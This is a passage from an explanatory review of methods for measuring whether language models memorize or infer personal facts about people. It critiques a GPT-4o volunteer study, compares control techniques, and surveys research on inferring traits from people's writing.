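| Date of birth | 44 | 4 | 83 |
| Height | 47 | 0 | 34 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate for ordinary people as for celebrities on gender and sexual orientation, but on occupation it was nine times as accurate for celebrities as for the volunteers. It also did poorly on other distinctive facts, giving none of the four phone numbers that volunteers tested, none of nine medical conditions, none of eight fathers' names and one of ten mothers' names.

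The 45 percent figure depends heavily on which features people chose to test. GPT-4o gave 421 correct answers across all features, including 101 about participants' gender and 164 about their sexual orientation, native language, eye colour or hair colour. On the other 42 features that anyone tested, it was right about 26 percent of the time. If each feature counted equally, however many people chose it, the average accuracy would be about 30 percent.

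One of the 11 features on the list is "number of people killed", which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who chose it, but the correct answer was presumably zero. Another is "awards received", with two correct answers out of three, although GPT-4o managed only 16 percent on famous people's awards. When Staufer and Morehouse discuss the most and least accurate features, they consider only those that at least ten people chose. Under that rule the list would have nine entries: the first six in the table, plus languages spoken, facial hair and place of education. Place of education only just qualifies, with six correct answers out of ten. The tool also often shortened names of several words to the first word, so a "correct" university may not have been very specific.

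These figures come from the study's full table of features. The study's text has slightly different figures for the same features, such as 74.3 percent for eye colour instead of 72.2, and Staufer and colleagues repeat the figures from the text. No number of correct answers out of 54 comes to 74.3 percent, so the text's figure must be based on a different number of people, perhaps only part of the sample. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

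Poor results on exact facts may be partly due to the tool. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that the instruction to correct the last word often reduced an answer to a single token, which is a handicap for dates and names of several words. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models recall obscure facts better.

### Facts that were online

GPT-4o was correct on 61 percent of the facts that participants had seen or posted online and on 32 percent of the others. Staufer and Morehouse conclude that inference is "not the full story", because a model can memorize only what was in its training data.

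The comparison mixes easy and hard features, however. Gender made up about a fifth of the facts that participants reported as online, and GPT-4o nearly always got it right. Without gender, the gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to roughly 20. Within single features, being online often made little difference to accuracy. Of the 30 people who tested their occupation, 25 said it was online, but GPT-4o got only two of the 30 right. GPT-4o was right for 72 percent of the people who tested their eye colour, though only a third of them had seen it online.

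Accuracy was no higher for participants who considered their names rare (46 percent) than for those who considered them common (50 percent). If the model were remembering individuals, it should do better with rare names, because fewer people share them. GPT-4o was right 50 percent of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28 percent of the time for those who thought it didn't. These results fit inference from names better than memory of individuals.

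### Two letters of the answer

The tool includes the first two letters of the true answer in some of its queries. Staufer and colleagues report that some readers thought the answer was shortened to protect privacy, when it was actually shortened to get around the limits of chat models. The company running the model still receives the name and the letters. The letters are also a hint, which is a more serious problem for the results. Anyone who knows a little about Greece could complete "Eleni Vorrinaki's birthplace is He".

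Only five of the 105 queries about her birthplace would contain the true letters, "He", but those five can change which town ranks first. Suppose GPT-4o answered "Heraklion" 26 times with an average corrected probability of 0.6, and "Athens" 24 times with 0.4. Heraklion would score 0.95 + 0.03 = 0.98 and Athens 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90, so Heraklion would come first. If all five queries with the true letters had produced "Heraklion", removing them would leave it with 21 answers. Athens would then score 0.97 and Heraklion 0.86, so the tool would wrongly rank Athens first.

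The hint did not always lead to a correct answer. Most people are right-handed, so most of the 17 volunteers who tested their handedness must have supplied "ri" or a similarly helpful fragment, yet GPT-4o was right about only one of them. It probably kept answering "ambidextrous", a default that several models showed, and the 100 queries with random fragments outweighed the five with the true letters. Accuracy for occupation also stayed at 7 percent despite the hint.

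Colours are more vulnerable because the random fragments always contain a vowel, so "br", "bl" and "gr" can come only from the participant's own answer. A person with blue eyes therefore gets five queries that point to blue. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply guessing, because it often recognized less common traits such as blue eyes, but these letters could account for some of that success.

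An experiment in the study's appendix bears on this, although Staufer and Morehouse ran it to find out how many random fragments they needed. They tried between 0 and 50 on Llama 3.1 8B with the famous people from the original WikiMem test. They scored each phrasing separately and counted how often the true answer ranked first. The rate was 53.0 percent with no random fragments, 53.5 percent with 20, and never above 54.1 percent. They concluded that 20 were enough and that more would only add computation.

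WikiMem compares the true answer with false alternatives, so removing them all would leave nothing to compare it with. In this experiment, removing all the random fragments made almost no difference, so they were hardly competing with the true answer. Without them, every query contained the true letters, and the rate measured only how often Llama could complete them. Llama may have learned about these celebrities, or a name and two letters may often be enough to guess the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every version included the true letters.

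The same experiment shows how much the method matters for individual features. On the same people and model, WikiMem put the right gender first in 5.6 percent of phrasings, and the fragment method did so in 53.9 percent. The higher figure makes Staufer's suspicion that safety training suppressed this fact look less likely. For birthplaces, WikiMem did better, with 77.0 percent against 41.9 percent, partly because small changes in wording can disrupt the fragment method. Llama correctly completed the sentence "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi" with "Mikkeli", but ranked the town much lower when the sentence said "birth location".

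The invented names can't show how much the hint helped either. An invented person has no true birthplace to take two letters from, and the fragments that Staufer and Morehouse used instead aren't specified. If they used only random ones, only the famous names came with a real hint, which could explain some of the difference in confidence.

Rerunning the volunteers' tests in two ways would settle the matter. One version would remove the true letters. The other would keep them but change the name, for instance by asking for the birthplaces of invented women with Cretan surnames, with "He" among the fragments each time.

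### People avoided the facts they feared most

In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, Staufer and Morehouse asked how concerned people would be if a model knew or fabricated particular facts about them. Concern was highest for phone numbers (3.62 on a scale from 1 to 4), followed by place of residence (3.52) and medical conditions (3.40). Half of the ratings for physical characteristics were "not at all" concerned. Participants most wanted to check the facts that worried them, and 60 percent said they were interested in using a tool to do so.

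The 303 people who actually used it showed a different overall pattern. Of these, 105 tested their gender, 47 their height and 24 their residence, but only nine tested a medical condition and four their phone number. These were not the same people as in the survey, so the comparison does not show that anyone avoided testing what they feared most.

Participants had good reasons for this reluctance. To find out whether a model has your phone number, you have to type it into a stranger's website. The tool kept the full number in the browser, but participants had to take that on trust. Staufer and colleagues also point out that a list full of harmless features makes the sensitive ones easy to skip. Staufer and Morehouse let people choose freely because they wanted truthful answers. Forcing people to enter a diagnosis would probably have led them to give false answers or leave.

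The study provides the least evidence about the information people worry about most, such as phone numbers. Even if GPT-4o could give the correct phone number for one person in four, a test on four people would find none about a third of the time.

### Few violations, many requests for control

Participants said 87 percent of the answers were not privacy violations and 4 percent were, and they were unsure about the rest. Even when GPT-4o was right, they called only 5 percent of its answers violations. The most common reaction was "neutral", at 68 percent, followed by confusion and surprise. Sexual orientation caused more discomfort than most features, and six of 61 people called the result a violation.

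Most people in the study had asked about things like their gender or hair colour, which anyone who meets them can see, and nobody saw GPT-4o produce their phone number or medical history. The study therefore doesn't show that people are unconcerned about what models reveal about them.

Yet 72 percent wanted models to erase or correct personal data about them. The question's wording helps explain the contrast. It first told participants that European law gives them a right to have personal data erased or corrected, then asked whether they would want models to do this with "any personal data they generate about you". That covers far more than the three answers they had just seen, and participants gave up nothing by saying yes. They replied in their own words, and the researchers sorted the replies into yes, no, unsure and other. Many who said yes felt that the data belonged to them, and one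 wanted it deleted because it "might be riddled with errors". Some who said no trusted that little about them was public. The 72 percent is good evidence that people want the option, but not that they objected to what the tool showed them.

Staufer and Morehouse recommend that regulators treat a model's consistent claims about a named person as personal data, whether or not they are true, and exclude guesses that vary from one query to the next. But consistency is a poor way to recognize a guess, because a model that guesses that everyone is ambidextrous is also consistent. Regulators would also need to compare the model's answers about that person with its answers about other names.

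Staufer and Morehouse also asked a data protection lawyer whether someone could use the tool's results to support a request for erasure. The lawyer wanted the results to include the date, the exact model version, the prompts, the number of queries and a measure of how stable the answer was, and suggested that people repeat the test in an ordinary chatbot. Staufer and Morehouse used the developer version of GPT-4o, which has fewer safety filters, and they acknowledge that their method cannot predict how often the model would make such claims in everyday use. Real conversations could also reveal more, since a user might mention a person's town or employer, whereas the tool supplied only a name.

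All the probes were in English and the Latin alphabet. If the newspaper item about Vorrinaki is in Greek, GPT-4o might not give her birthplace when the tool asks in English, but might give it to someone who asks in Greek.

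## Telling memory from inference and guesswork

GPT-4o answered almost half of the volunteers' questions correctly, but as Staufer and colleagues argue, correct answers alone can't show how many came from memory, inference or guesswork. To find out, a tester has to compare them with the model's answers in cases where one of those explanations can't apply.

### Changing the name

Suppose a tester asks a model many times where Eleni Vorrinaki was born, then asks the same question about other people.

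| Subject of the question | Replies naming Heraklion (%) |
|---|---|
| "This person" | 0 |
| Invented women with names from all over Greece | 4 |
| Invented women with Cretan surnames | 41 |
| Eleni Vorrinaki | 46 |

The question about a generic person shows what the model outputs without a name, and rules out that it outputs "Heraklion" for everybody. A tester who made only this comparison would mistake the jump from 0 to 46 percent for memory, although most of it comes from the surname. Staufer and Morehouse, who subtract a generic baseline, acknowledge that this cannot separate data about one person from generalization over many similar people.

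Hartmann and colleagues describe a measure called KaRR that makes a second comparison, keeping the name but removing the relationship, here "was born in". This would show whether a model tends to write "Heraklion" after Vorrinaki's name in any sentence, perhaps because she works there.

A generic baseline can also hide real memories. For models whose probabilities are unavailable, Staufer and Morehouse's confidence score excludes any reply that matches the reply for "Person". If a model calls everyone right-handed, the score will miss that it has memorized that a particular man is right-handed.

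An invented name rules out memory if no real person has it, but it measures inference well only if it carries the same cues as the real name. In the table, the baseline is 4 percent with names from all over Greece and 41 percent with Cretan surnames, so using the first baseline would make Vorrinaki's 46 percent look like memory. Some models may also treat unfamiliar names differently. Ministral 8B's confidence fell almost to zero for invented people, which Staufer and Morehouse suspect is a deliberate safeguard. If a model guesses more readily about names in its training data than about unfamiliar ones, its correct guesses about real people will also look like memory.

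Using a real person with a similar name as the comparison avoids implausible combinations of first name and surname. The tester could ask about another Eleni from Crete whose surname ends in -aki. But the model may have memorized facts about her too, or may confuse either woman with someone better known, a problem that Staufer and colleagues raise. If the second Eleni was also born in Heraklion, a correct answer for both women doesn't show whether the model remembered or guessed. The tester therefore needs a group of people with similar names whose birthplaces are known.

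### Changing the answers

Another control keeps the model's replies but shuffles the true answers, so the tester checks each reply against another subject's facts. If accuracy barely falls, the replies reflect the group as a whole and contain little information about the individuals in it. Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to phone numbers and addresses, using the probability of another person's detail as the baseline.

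Shuffling facts across a mixed group doesn't rule out guessing from names. If the tester swaps a Greek volunteer's native language with a Polish volunteer's, accuracy collapses even if the model worked out both languages from the names. Shuffling only among people of the same country and sex removes most of this effect, but it needs many subjects. With 303 volunteers from 19 countries who each tested three facts, most groups would be nearly empty.

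The tester can also compare the model's accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the most common answer for each subject's country. For native language, this rule would be right for nearly everyone. For birthplace, it would give Athens for every Greek, so a model that guesses Heraklion from a surname ending in -aki would beat it without having memorized anything. A model that beats the rule is therefore using more than nationality, but it may still be guessing from region, age or family background.

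### People who are not in the training data

Luo and colleagues used models trained on a public dataset, so they could identify real people who were absent from it. These people have natural names, but the models cannot have memorized anything about them. The largest model produced email addresses from names and common address patterns whether or not the addresses were in the training data. Correct phone numbers also depended on hints, and many came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, such as a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by one or two.

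This control is rarely available for commercial models, whose training data are secret. Without it, testers could try membership inference, which uses a model's confidence in a passage to judge whether the passage was in its training data. Luo and colleagues tried eight such methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages, and the results were close to chance. The models they tested are small and old, but the result suggests that these methods can't reliably show that someone is absent from the training data.

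People who never appear in a huge collection of web pages may also differ from those who do. They are probably younger than average or less active online, and their jobs or home towns may be harder for a model to guess. The tester would then set the baseline too low and mistake some guesses for memory when testing people who do appear.

### Planted records and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) used planted records in *The Secret Sharer* to define a measure called exposure. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, the method adds a sentence such as "The random number is", followed by a number drawn at random, to the training data. After training, the tester ranks every possible number by how likely the model finds the sentence with that number in it. Exposure measures how much guessing the model saves:

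exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possibilities) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank of the true number).

With a million possible numbers, the true one has an exposure of about 20 if it ranks first and about 10 if it ranks thousandth. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed. If the number was not in the training data, it has an even chance of ranking in the bottom half, where exposure is below 1.

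Because the number is random, the model can't infer it from cues, so a very high exposure is strong evidence of memory. High exposure is weaker evidence for a birthplace, which the model may be able to infer from a person's name. If a tester ranked every town in Greece after "Eleni Vorrinaki was born in", Heraklion would come near the top because of her surname.

*Hubble* planted more realistic records. It randomly assigned each text to appear up to 256 times or not at all, so the omitted texts served as a control group. It also trained matching models without any planted text, and removed 7,540 existing documents that overlapped with the planted ones and would have made the copy counts wrong. Its invented biographies contain nine details each, including nationality, birthday and a random identification code. The names suit the nationalities, so a model could guess a person's nationality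 from the name without having seen the biography, but it couldn't guess the code that way.

Models memorized more from the same number of copies when the training set had 100 billion tokens than when it had 500 billion. They could also forget records that appeared only early in training. These results suggest that a planted record in a small experiment may be easier to retain than Vorrinaki's newspaper item in a commercial training set, since Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens. But commercial models are also larger than the *Hubble* models, which makes records easier to retain.

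TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, uses fictitious authors, so a model can learn facts about them only from the benchmark's own text. Testing a model that hasn't been trained on that text shows how many answers it can guess from the authors' names. This makes it clear whether an unlearning method has removed something. But what a model recalls about an author after deliberate training is little evidence of what it would retain from one passing mention on the web.

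*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also uses planted records. Staufer and Morehouse place it among audits that estimate leakage across a whole population. Such an audit can show how readily a model retains a certain kind of record, but it can't show whether a correct answer about Vorrinaki came from memory, because nobody planted a record about her.

### Training with and without a document

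To find out whether one real document is responsible for an answer, a researcher can train models without it. Hartmann and colleagues describe a measure called counterfactual memorization, which compares how accurately models predict the tokens of a document *d*:

memorization of *d* = average accuracy of models trained with *d* − average accuracy of models trained without *d*.

One proposed test is to remove every occurrence of a fact from the training data, train a model on the rest, and check whether it can still supply the fact. If it can, it must have inferred or guessed the answer.

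The most direct control for measuring the contribution of memory is to compare models trained with and without a particular item. Suppose models trained on all the available text name Heraklion as Vorrinaki's birthplace 46 percent of the time, and models trained without the reunion item do so 41 percent of the time. The item then accounts for 5 of the 46 percentage points.

It is also the most expensive, because it requires access to the training data and several full training runs on each version of that data. The result is an average across models trained the same way, so it doesn't show what one particular finished model has memorized. The method can also miss memorization when the fact appears more than once in the data. If a second newspaper had printed Vorrinaki's birthplace, removing the first item might change nothing, even though the models had learned from both. To rule this out,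 the researcher would have to find and remove every page that states the fact, including those in Greek.

### Two correct dates of birth

A full date of birth has about 35,000 possibilities, which makes it so hard to guess that a tester can do without most of these controls. GPT-4o gave the right date for 2 of the 44 volunteers who tested it. If every date were equally likely, guessing would produce two or more correct answers in fewer than one in a million such tests. Even if the guesses were limited to a 20-year span that included every volunteer's date of birth, the chance would be only about one in 56,000.

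An accuracy of 4.4 percent for date of birth could be much better evidence of memory than GPT-4o's 94 percent for gender. Half of the 44 volunteers said their date of birth was online, so GPT-4o may well have seen some of the dates in training.

The argument depends on the answers being complete dates that the queries did not give away, and the volunteers' tool leaves doubts about both. Some queries contained the first two characters of the true answer. For anyone who typed the day first, those characters revealed the day and left 240 possible dates within the 20 years. If every query had contained this hint, the chance of two or more correct guesses would be about 1.5 percent. The tool also often shortened its answers. If volunteers saw only a year and accepted it, guessing within a 20-year range would be right for about two people in 44, which is how many GPT-4o got right.

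A cleaner test would ask for the full date and include none of its digits in the query. Two correct answers would then be persuasive, even if the other 42 were wrong.

### Sexual orientation and the majority answer

Sexual orientation has only a few common answers, and one of them is right for most people. GPT-4o answered correctly for 51 of the 61 volunteers who tested it (83.6 percent), though the text of Staufer and Morehouse's study gives 82.9 percent.

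A program that ignored the names and always answered "heterosexual" would be right as often as there were heterosexual people among those 61 volunteers. It would tie with GPT-4o if 51 of them were heterosexual and beat it if more were. If nine in ten were, it would get 55 right.

Nobody can calculate the program's actual score from the published results. The survey asked about age, education, gender and field of work, but not sexual orientation, and the volunteers' true answers stayed in their browsers. National figures would be only a rough substitute, because the volunteers were 33 on average and chose which facts to test. Still, GPT-4o's score would be impressive only if considerably fewer than 51 of the 61 were heterosexual.

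Shuffling the answers would probably make little difference either. Suppose 55 volunteers were heterosexual and GPT-4o gave that answer for 55 people. If the tester compared each reply with a randomly chosen volunteer's true answer, at least 81 percent would match on average.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was giving the majority answer. Staufer and Morehouse list "bisexual" among models' default answers, and the letters "he" in some queries could have led GPT-4o to answer "heterosexual". But an accuracy of 83 percent is not evidence that it had information about any of these people.

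Gender is a useful contrast because the study does report the volunteers' gender. About 62 percent were men, so always answering "male" would be right about that often. GPT-4o was right 94 percent of the time, so it was clearly doing more than giving the majority answer, but first names are enough to explain the difference. A majority baseline can show that a high score is unremarkable, but a score well above it doesn't show that the model remembers the individuals.

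### Blue eyes

GPT-4o did fairly well even on less common traits such as blue eyes, which Staufer and Morehouse took as evidence that it was not simply guessing. They call this analysis exploratory and say they cannot fully rule out an effect of names.

The result rules out a model that always answers "brown", since it would get every blue-eyed volunteer wrong. But the volunteers all lived in the European Union, about half of them in Portugal, Poland or Italy. Brown is the most common eye colour worldwide, while blue eyes are much more common in some EU countries than in others. A model can therefore do well on both colours by guessing brown for people with Portuguese names and blue for people with Swedish ones.

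This example with 100 invented people shows how.

| Origin of name | People | Brown eyes | Blue eyes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 60 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Northern Europe | 40 | 12 | 24 | 4 |

Always answering "brown" would be right for 60 of the 100 people. Answering "brown" for southern names and "blue" for northern ones would be right for 48 + 24 = 72 people. This matches GPT-4o's 72 percent score on eye colour, though the guesser knows only where each person's name comes from. Its "brown" answers are right 80 percent of the time and its "blue" answers 60 percent of the time, although only 30 percent of the group have blue eyes.

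The way Staufer and Morehouse group the results makes this pattern easier to produce. Their chart sorts volunteers by GPT-4o's answers because the study did not store the true values. It therefore shows how often GPT-4o was right when it answered "blue", not how many of the blue-eyed volunteers it recognized. In the example, the guesser misses all six blue-eyed people with southern names.

Those six would be a better test. If a model can pick out the blue-eyed people among volunteers with Portuguese names, their origins cannot explain its success. The tester would also have to keep the letters of the true answer out of the queries.

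### Whether the route matters to the person

Luo and colleagues argue that counting guesses from cues as memorization exaggerates the privacy risk. Staufer and Morehouse take nearly the opposite view. They write that a model's output about a named individual is what matters to that person and to regulators, whether or not it comes from a single memorized record.

The argument that it doesn't matter whether a model memorized or inferred a fact is strong when the fact is dangerous. Suppose a man lives in a town where people would attack him for being gay, and a chatbot tells his neighbour that he is. He is in danger whether the chatbot memorized a forum post or inferred it from something else. Inference can be harder to escape, because it also affects people who have never put anything about themselves online. A false inference could put a heterosexual man in the same danger.

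The controls matter for measuring harm as well as memory. A chatbot that calls every man heterosexual will usually be right, but a neighbour who asks it about one man learns nothing new about him. To find out how much someone could learn about him from the chatbot, a tester has to compare its answer about him with its answers about similar men.

How a model arrived at a claim also matters in the rules that Staufer and Morehouse propose. People would have a right to see data that a company obtained from them or from another source, but not data that a model inferred. They could have inferences corrected or erased only in some cases. A regulator applying these rules would have to determine where a claim came from.

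## Inferring facts from what a person wrote

A model can also use a person's writing to infer facts about them, even if they appear nowhere in its training data. Suppose Eleni Vorrinaki posts on a forum under a pseudonym. She complains about traffic on the road to Knossos, and a month later she mentions that a patient bit her finger. Anyone can paste her comments into a chatbot and ask where the writer lives and what she does for a living. Knossos is just outside Heraklion, and few jobs involve putting fingers in patients' mouths, so the model could guess that she lives near Heraklion and works in dentistry. Unlike guessing from a surname, this doesn't require her name.

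### The Reddit profiles

Most later tests build on the one by Staab, Vero and colleagues in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They collected 5,814 comments that 520 people had posted on Reddit between 2012 and early 2016. They gave each person's comments to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses about each of eight traits. In one of their illustrations, a commuter complained about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

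Two of the researchers produced the answer key by reading the 520 people's comments and recording every trait they could work out, without asking the people themselves. This took 112 hours of work. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for their own certainty, and they could use a search engine for the hardest ones. They could also see which forum a comment came from, such as one for Houston, while the models saw only the text. The test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

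GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time. The largest Llama 2 model managed 66 percent and the smallest 51 percent.

| Trait | Profiles with a usable label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8 |
| Location | 232 | 86.2 |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5 |
| Age, within five years | 120 | 78.3 |
| Education | 115 | 67.8 |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6 |
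| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5 |

One of GPT-4's three guesses was right 95.2 percent of the time, partly because some traits had few possible answers. Three guesses cover both answers the test allowed for sex and three of the four for relationship status, and these two traits supply 42 percent of the labels. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem. When a model inferred how often people get emotional support, its first guess was right 40 percent of the time and one of its three guesses was right 81 percent of the time, which the paper attributes to the small number of possible answers.

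The labels are inferences, so 85.5 percent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader. To check the labels, Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the data. The two readers agreed on 222 of 246 traits, and on those GPT-4 matched their label 92.7 percent of the time, so some of its apparent errors probably came from doubtful labels. But if both readers made the same mistaken assumption, a model that also made it would be counted as correct.

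The comments were old and public, so the models might have been trained on them. To check for memorization, Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginning of each of the 720 comments with at least 100 tokens and compared the continuation with the real last 50 tokens. They read every close match and found only text that appears all over the web, such as two well-known jokes and 13 web addresses. They could not run this check on the Claude models. The check would also miss a fact that a model had stored without its wording, but the prompts included no username that a model could have linked to such a fact.

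Hiding the obvious details gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool had masked the places, names, dates and numbers it detected, GPT-4 still got about 55 percent of locations right. Masking cut its accuracy from 85 to 44 percent on traits that people had stated outright, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest traits, which depended on indirect clues.

### Invented writers

Staab and colleagues published 525 synthetic examples instead of the Reddit profiles, because the profiles' labels would expose real people. In each example, a chatbot asks a leading question and a second chatbot, playing one of 40 invented people, answers it. The researchers dropped examples that did not contain the intended clue. GPT-4 guessed the personal fact correctly in 73.7 percent of the rest.

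*On the Privacy of LLMs* used these 525 conversations to compare ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Newer models trained on more text generally did better. For example, the Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the Llama 2 models, trained on 2 trillion. These models differ in many other ways, so the amount of text may not be the reason. Size did not reliably predict performance, since Llama 2 13B did much worse than several smaller models. Gemma 4 12B beat the larger Qwen3 14B, but it also scored every model's free-text answers, including its own, and may have favoured answers phrased like its own.

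*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger replacement, SynthPAI, which imitates whole Reddit discussions. GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, each with a writing style, and language models playing these people wrote 7,823 comments in 103 discussions. Forty volunteers tried to tell the comments from real ones and were right 51.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

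GPT-4 scored 76 percent on SynthPAI, a set of synthetic comments, about ten points lower than on the real Reddit profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues explain that real people sometimes state their age or city outright, while the models that wrote the synthetic comments were told not to. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the synthetic users also have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users.

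In other ways, SynthPAI is easier than real text. Yukhymenko and colleagues instructed the models to write comments that strongly reflect their profiles, so a few words contain many clues. If a model wrote a nurse's comments from a stereotype of nurses, inference is also easier for another model with the same stereotype. And when a human reader inferred something that contradicted the invented profile, the researchers removed that label. Before this step, the readers' labels matched the profiles 83 percent of the time, so the dataset leaves out many of the cases where a comment misleads its reader, which also occur in real text.

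The same method can do well on both synthetic and real comments. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o each person's comments directly and scored both datasets by the same rules. The model got 88.7 percent of traits right on SynthPAI and 92.1 percent on the histories of 208 real Reddit users, even though the researchers had filtered out direct statements of the answers. But the test on real users covered only age and sex, and those users had written about 450 comments each, compared with 26 for a SynthPAI profile.

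### What people expect a model to notice

People are poor at predicting what a model will infer from a comment. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each of 240 American adults four SynthPAI comments and asked how likely a model was to infer each of the eight traits. Participants rated the trait that the comment revealed as "likely" or "very likely" 48 percent of the time, compared with the 40 percent expected from picking one of the five ratings at random. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. They also often expected a model to infer traits that the comment did not reveal.

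Participants then learned which trait the comment revealed and tried to rewrite it to hide that trait. They succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for ChatGPT. Participants most commonly paraphrased, which often kept the clue. In one comment, the phrase "driving them around" revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to "gave them rides", and the model still guessed the occupation. Replacing a specific detail with a general one worked much better.

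The 28 percent may be too pessimistic, because a rewrite counted as a failure whenever the model still gave the right answer, even if no clue remained. In one case a privacy tool replaced "my wife" with "a family member", and the model still guessed correctly, on the basis that people with families are often married. This is close to guessing from base rates, which no rewording can prevent. The participants were also judging comments by invented strangers, and might do better or worse with their own.

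### Newer models and unexpected writers

Models from 2026 still infer some facts more reliably than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred about people from conversations. Its inferences scored high 90 percent of the time for the languages a person uses, 67 percent for current residence and 45 percent for family composition.

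Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models on writers who defy expectations. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and with many reservations, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to a student's age and gender, and random matching would get a third of them right. The last column shows how often a model with no list of ages to choose from guessed within three years of the 17-year-old's age or gave a range that included it.

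| Model | Correct matches (%) | Age of the 17-year-old, no list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 0 |

The three texts were chosen because they were misleading, so they can't show how often models misjudge people in general. But they illustrate why the source of the ground truth matters. Lee had the students' recorded ages. If a labeller had judged age from the writing, as in the Reddit test, they might have labelled the 17-year-old an adult, and the models that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct.

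### What a random sample would add

The 520 profiles that Staab and colleagues call randomly sampled were only partly chosen at random. The researchers started with more than a billion comments and kept about 50 million from 381 forums likely to reveal personal traits, such as those for particular cities, new mothers or nurses. Labellers then looked at randomly drawn users from those forums and were told to assemble a set of profiles that contained personal information, so they excluded users whose comments revealed none.

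Other collections of real writers have a similar bias. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, which labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for statements in which they disclose a trait. Khan and colleagues took ages and sexes from the tags that some users display beside their usernames. Those labels have the advantage of coming from the writers themselves, but people who advertise their age may also reveal other clues more freely.

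Even in the 520 chosen profiles, the labellers found a usable answer for only about a quarter of the traits, 1,066 of a possible 4,160. GPT-4 got 38 of the 41 labelled birthplaces right, but the test provides no evidence about the other 479 people's birthplaces.

A model's accuracy can look much higher when a test includes only people whose comments gave a labeller enough clues. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 forum users at random and asks each where they live. For 200 of them, a careful reader could work out the answer from their comments, and the model gets 85 percent of those right, or 170 people. For the other 800, it guesses the country's largest city, which is right for 80. Its accuracy is 85 percent on the 200 people a labeller would have kept, but 25 percent on all 1,000.

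The closest thing to such a test is in Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves outright, then had Llama 3.3 70B infer the three traits for 1,057 people. Nobody had checked beforehand whether the histories contained clues. Combining the study's results for each group gives the following overall accuracy.

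| Trait | Always giving the most common answer (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43 | 81 |
| Gender | 66 | 76 |
| Age, in four brackets | 40 | 52 |

The model inferred a lot about country, partly because the Brazilians' Portuguese revealed where they were from. For gender and age, it beat always guessing the most common answer by only 10 to 12 points. It correctly identified half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, often because it associated technical questions with men and modern interests with youth. These results are not directly comparable with the Reddit test, since the model, the traits and the kind of text all differ, and removing self-descriptions made the task harder. The participants were paid volunteers who used ChatGPT, so they are not a random sample of writers.

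A clue about a writer's traits can be real but weak. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 survey respondents who had reported their own traits. News and social issues made up 15 percent of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 49 percent of posts by those aged 65 and over. A post on these topics therefore makes an older author more likely but doesn't establish the author's age, because young people write about them too.

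A random sample would also show what a model does when a person's writing contains no clues. *DAIQ* (2025) tests this with questions that contain no demographic clues, and counts any guess about the person asking as a mistake. With real writers, a tester could report how often the model answers as well as how often its answers are right. If Vorrinaki had never mentioned Knossos or her patient, a labeller would have skipped her profile. A random sample would keep it, and a model that confidently placed her in Athens would lose a point.

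## Assistants that search the web

An assistant with a search tool can look up Eleni Vorrinaki regardless of what its model retained about her in training. The assistant sends a query to a search engine, receives text from some of the pages, and adds that text to the prompt before it answers. The model then only has to read that she was born in Heraklion, which is much easier than recalling it. Retrieval can succeed with one copy of a text, while memorization usually takes many. Whether retrieval succeeds depends on whether the search engine lists the newspaper item, her name is distinctive enough to separate her from other people, and the assistant opens the right page.

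Mireshghallah and Li sort privacy incidents involving language models into five types: leaks of training data, direct attribute aggregation, inferences about people, leaks of users' conversations through the company that holds them, and leaks of documents that an assistant handles for its user. In direct attribute aggregation, the model finds and gathers public but scattered details about a bystander. They argue that the most pressing harms lie outside memorization. Much of what a model can recite from its training data was already public, whereas an assistant lets a stranger easily gather scattered details that used to take real effort to collect. This is a good argument for studying retrieval, but it rests on examples and a count of research papers. The count shows that researchers have neglected the subject, not how often people are harmed, which can only be measured by having assistants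 search for real people.

### Profiles of sixty people who agreed

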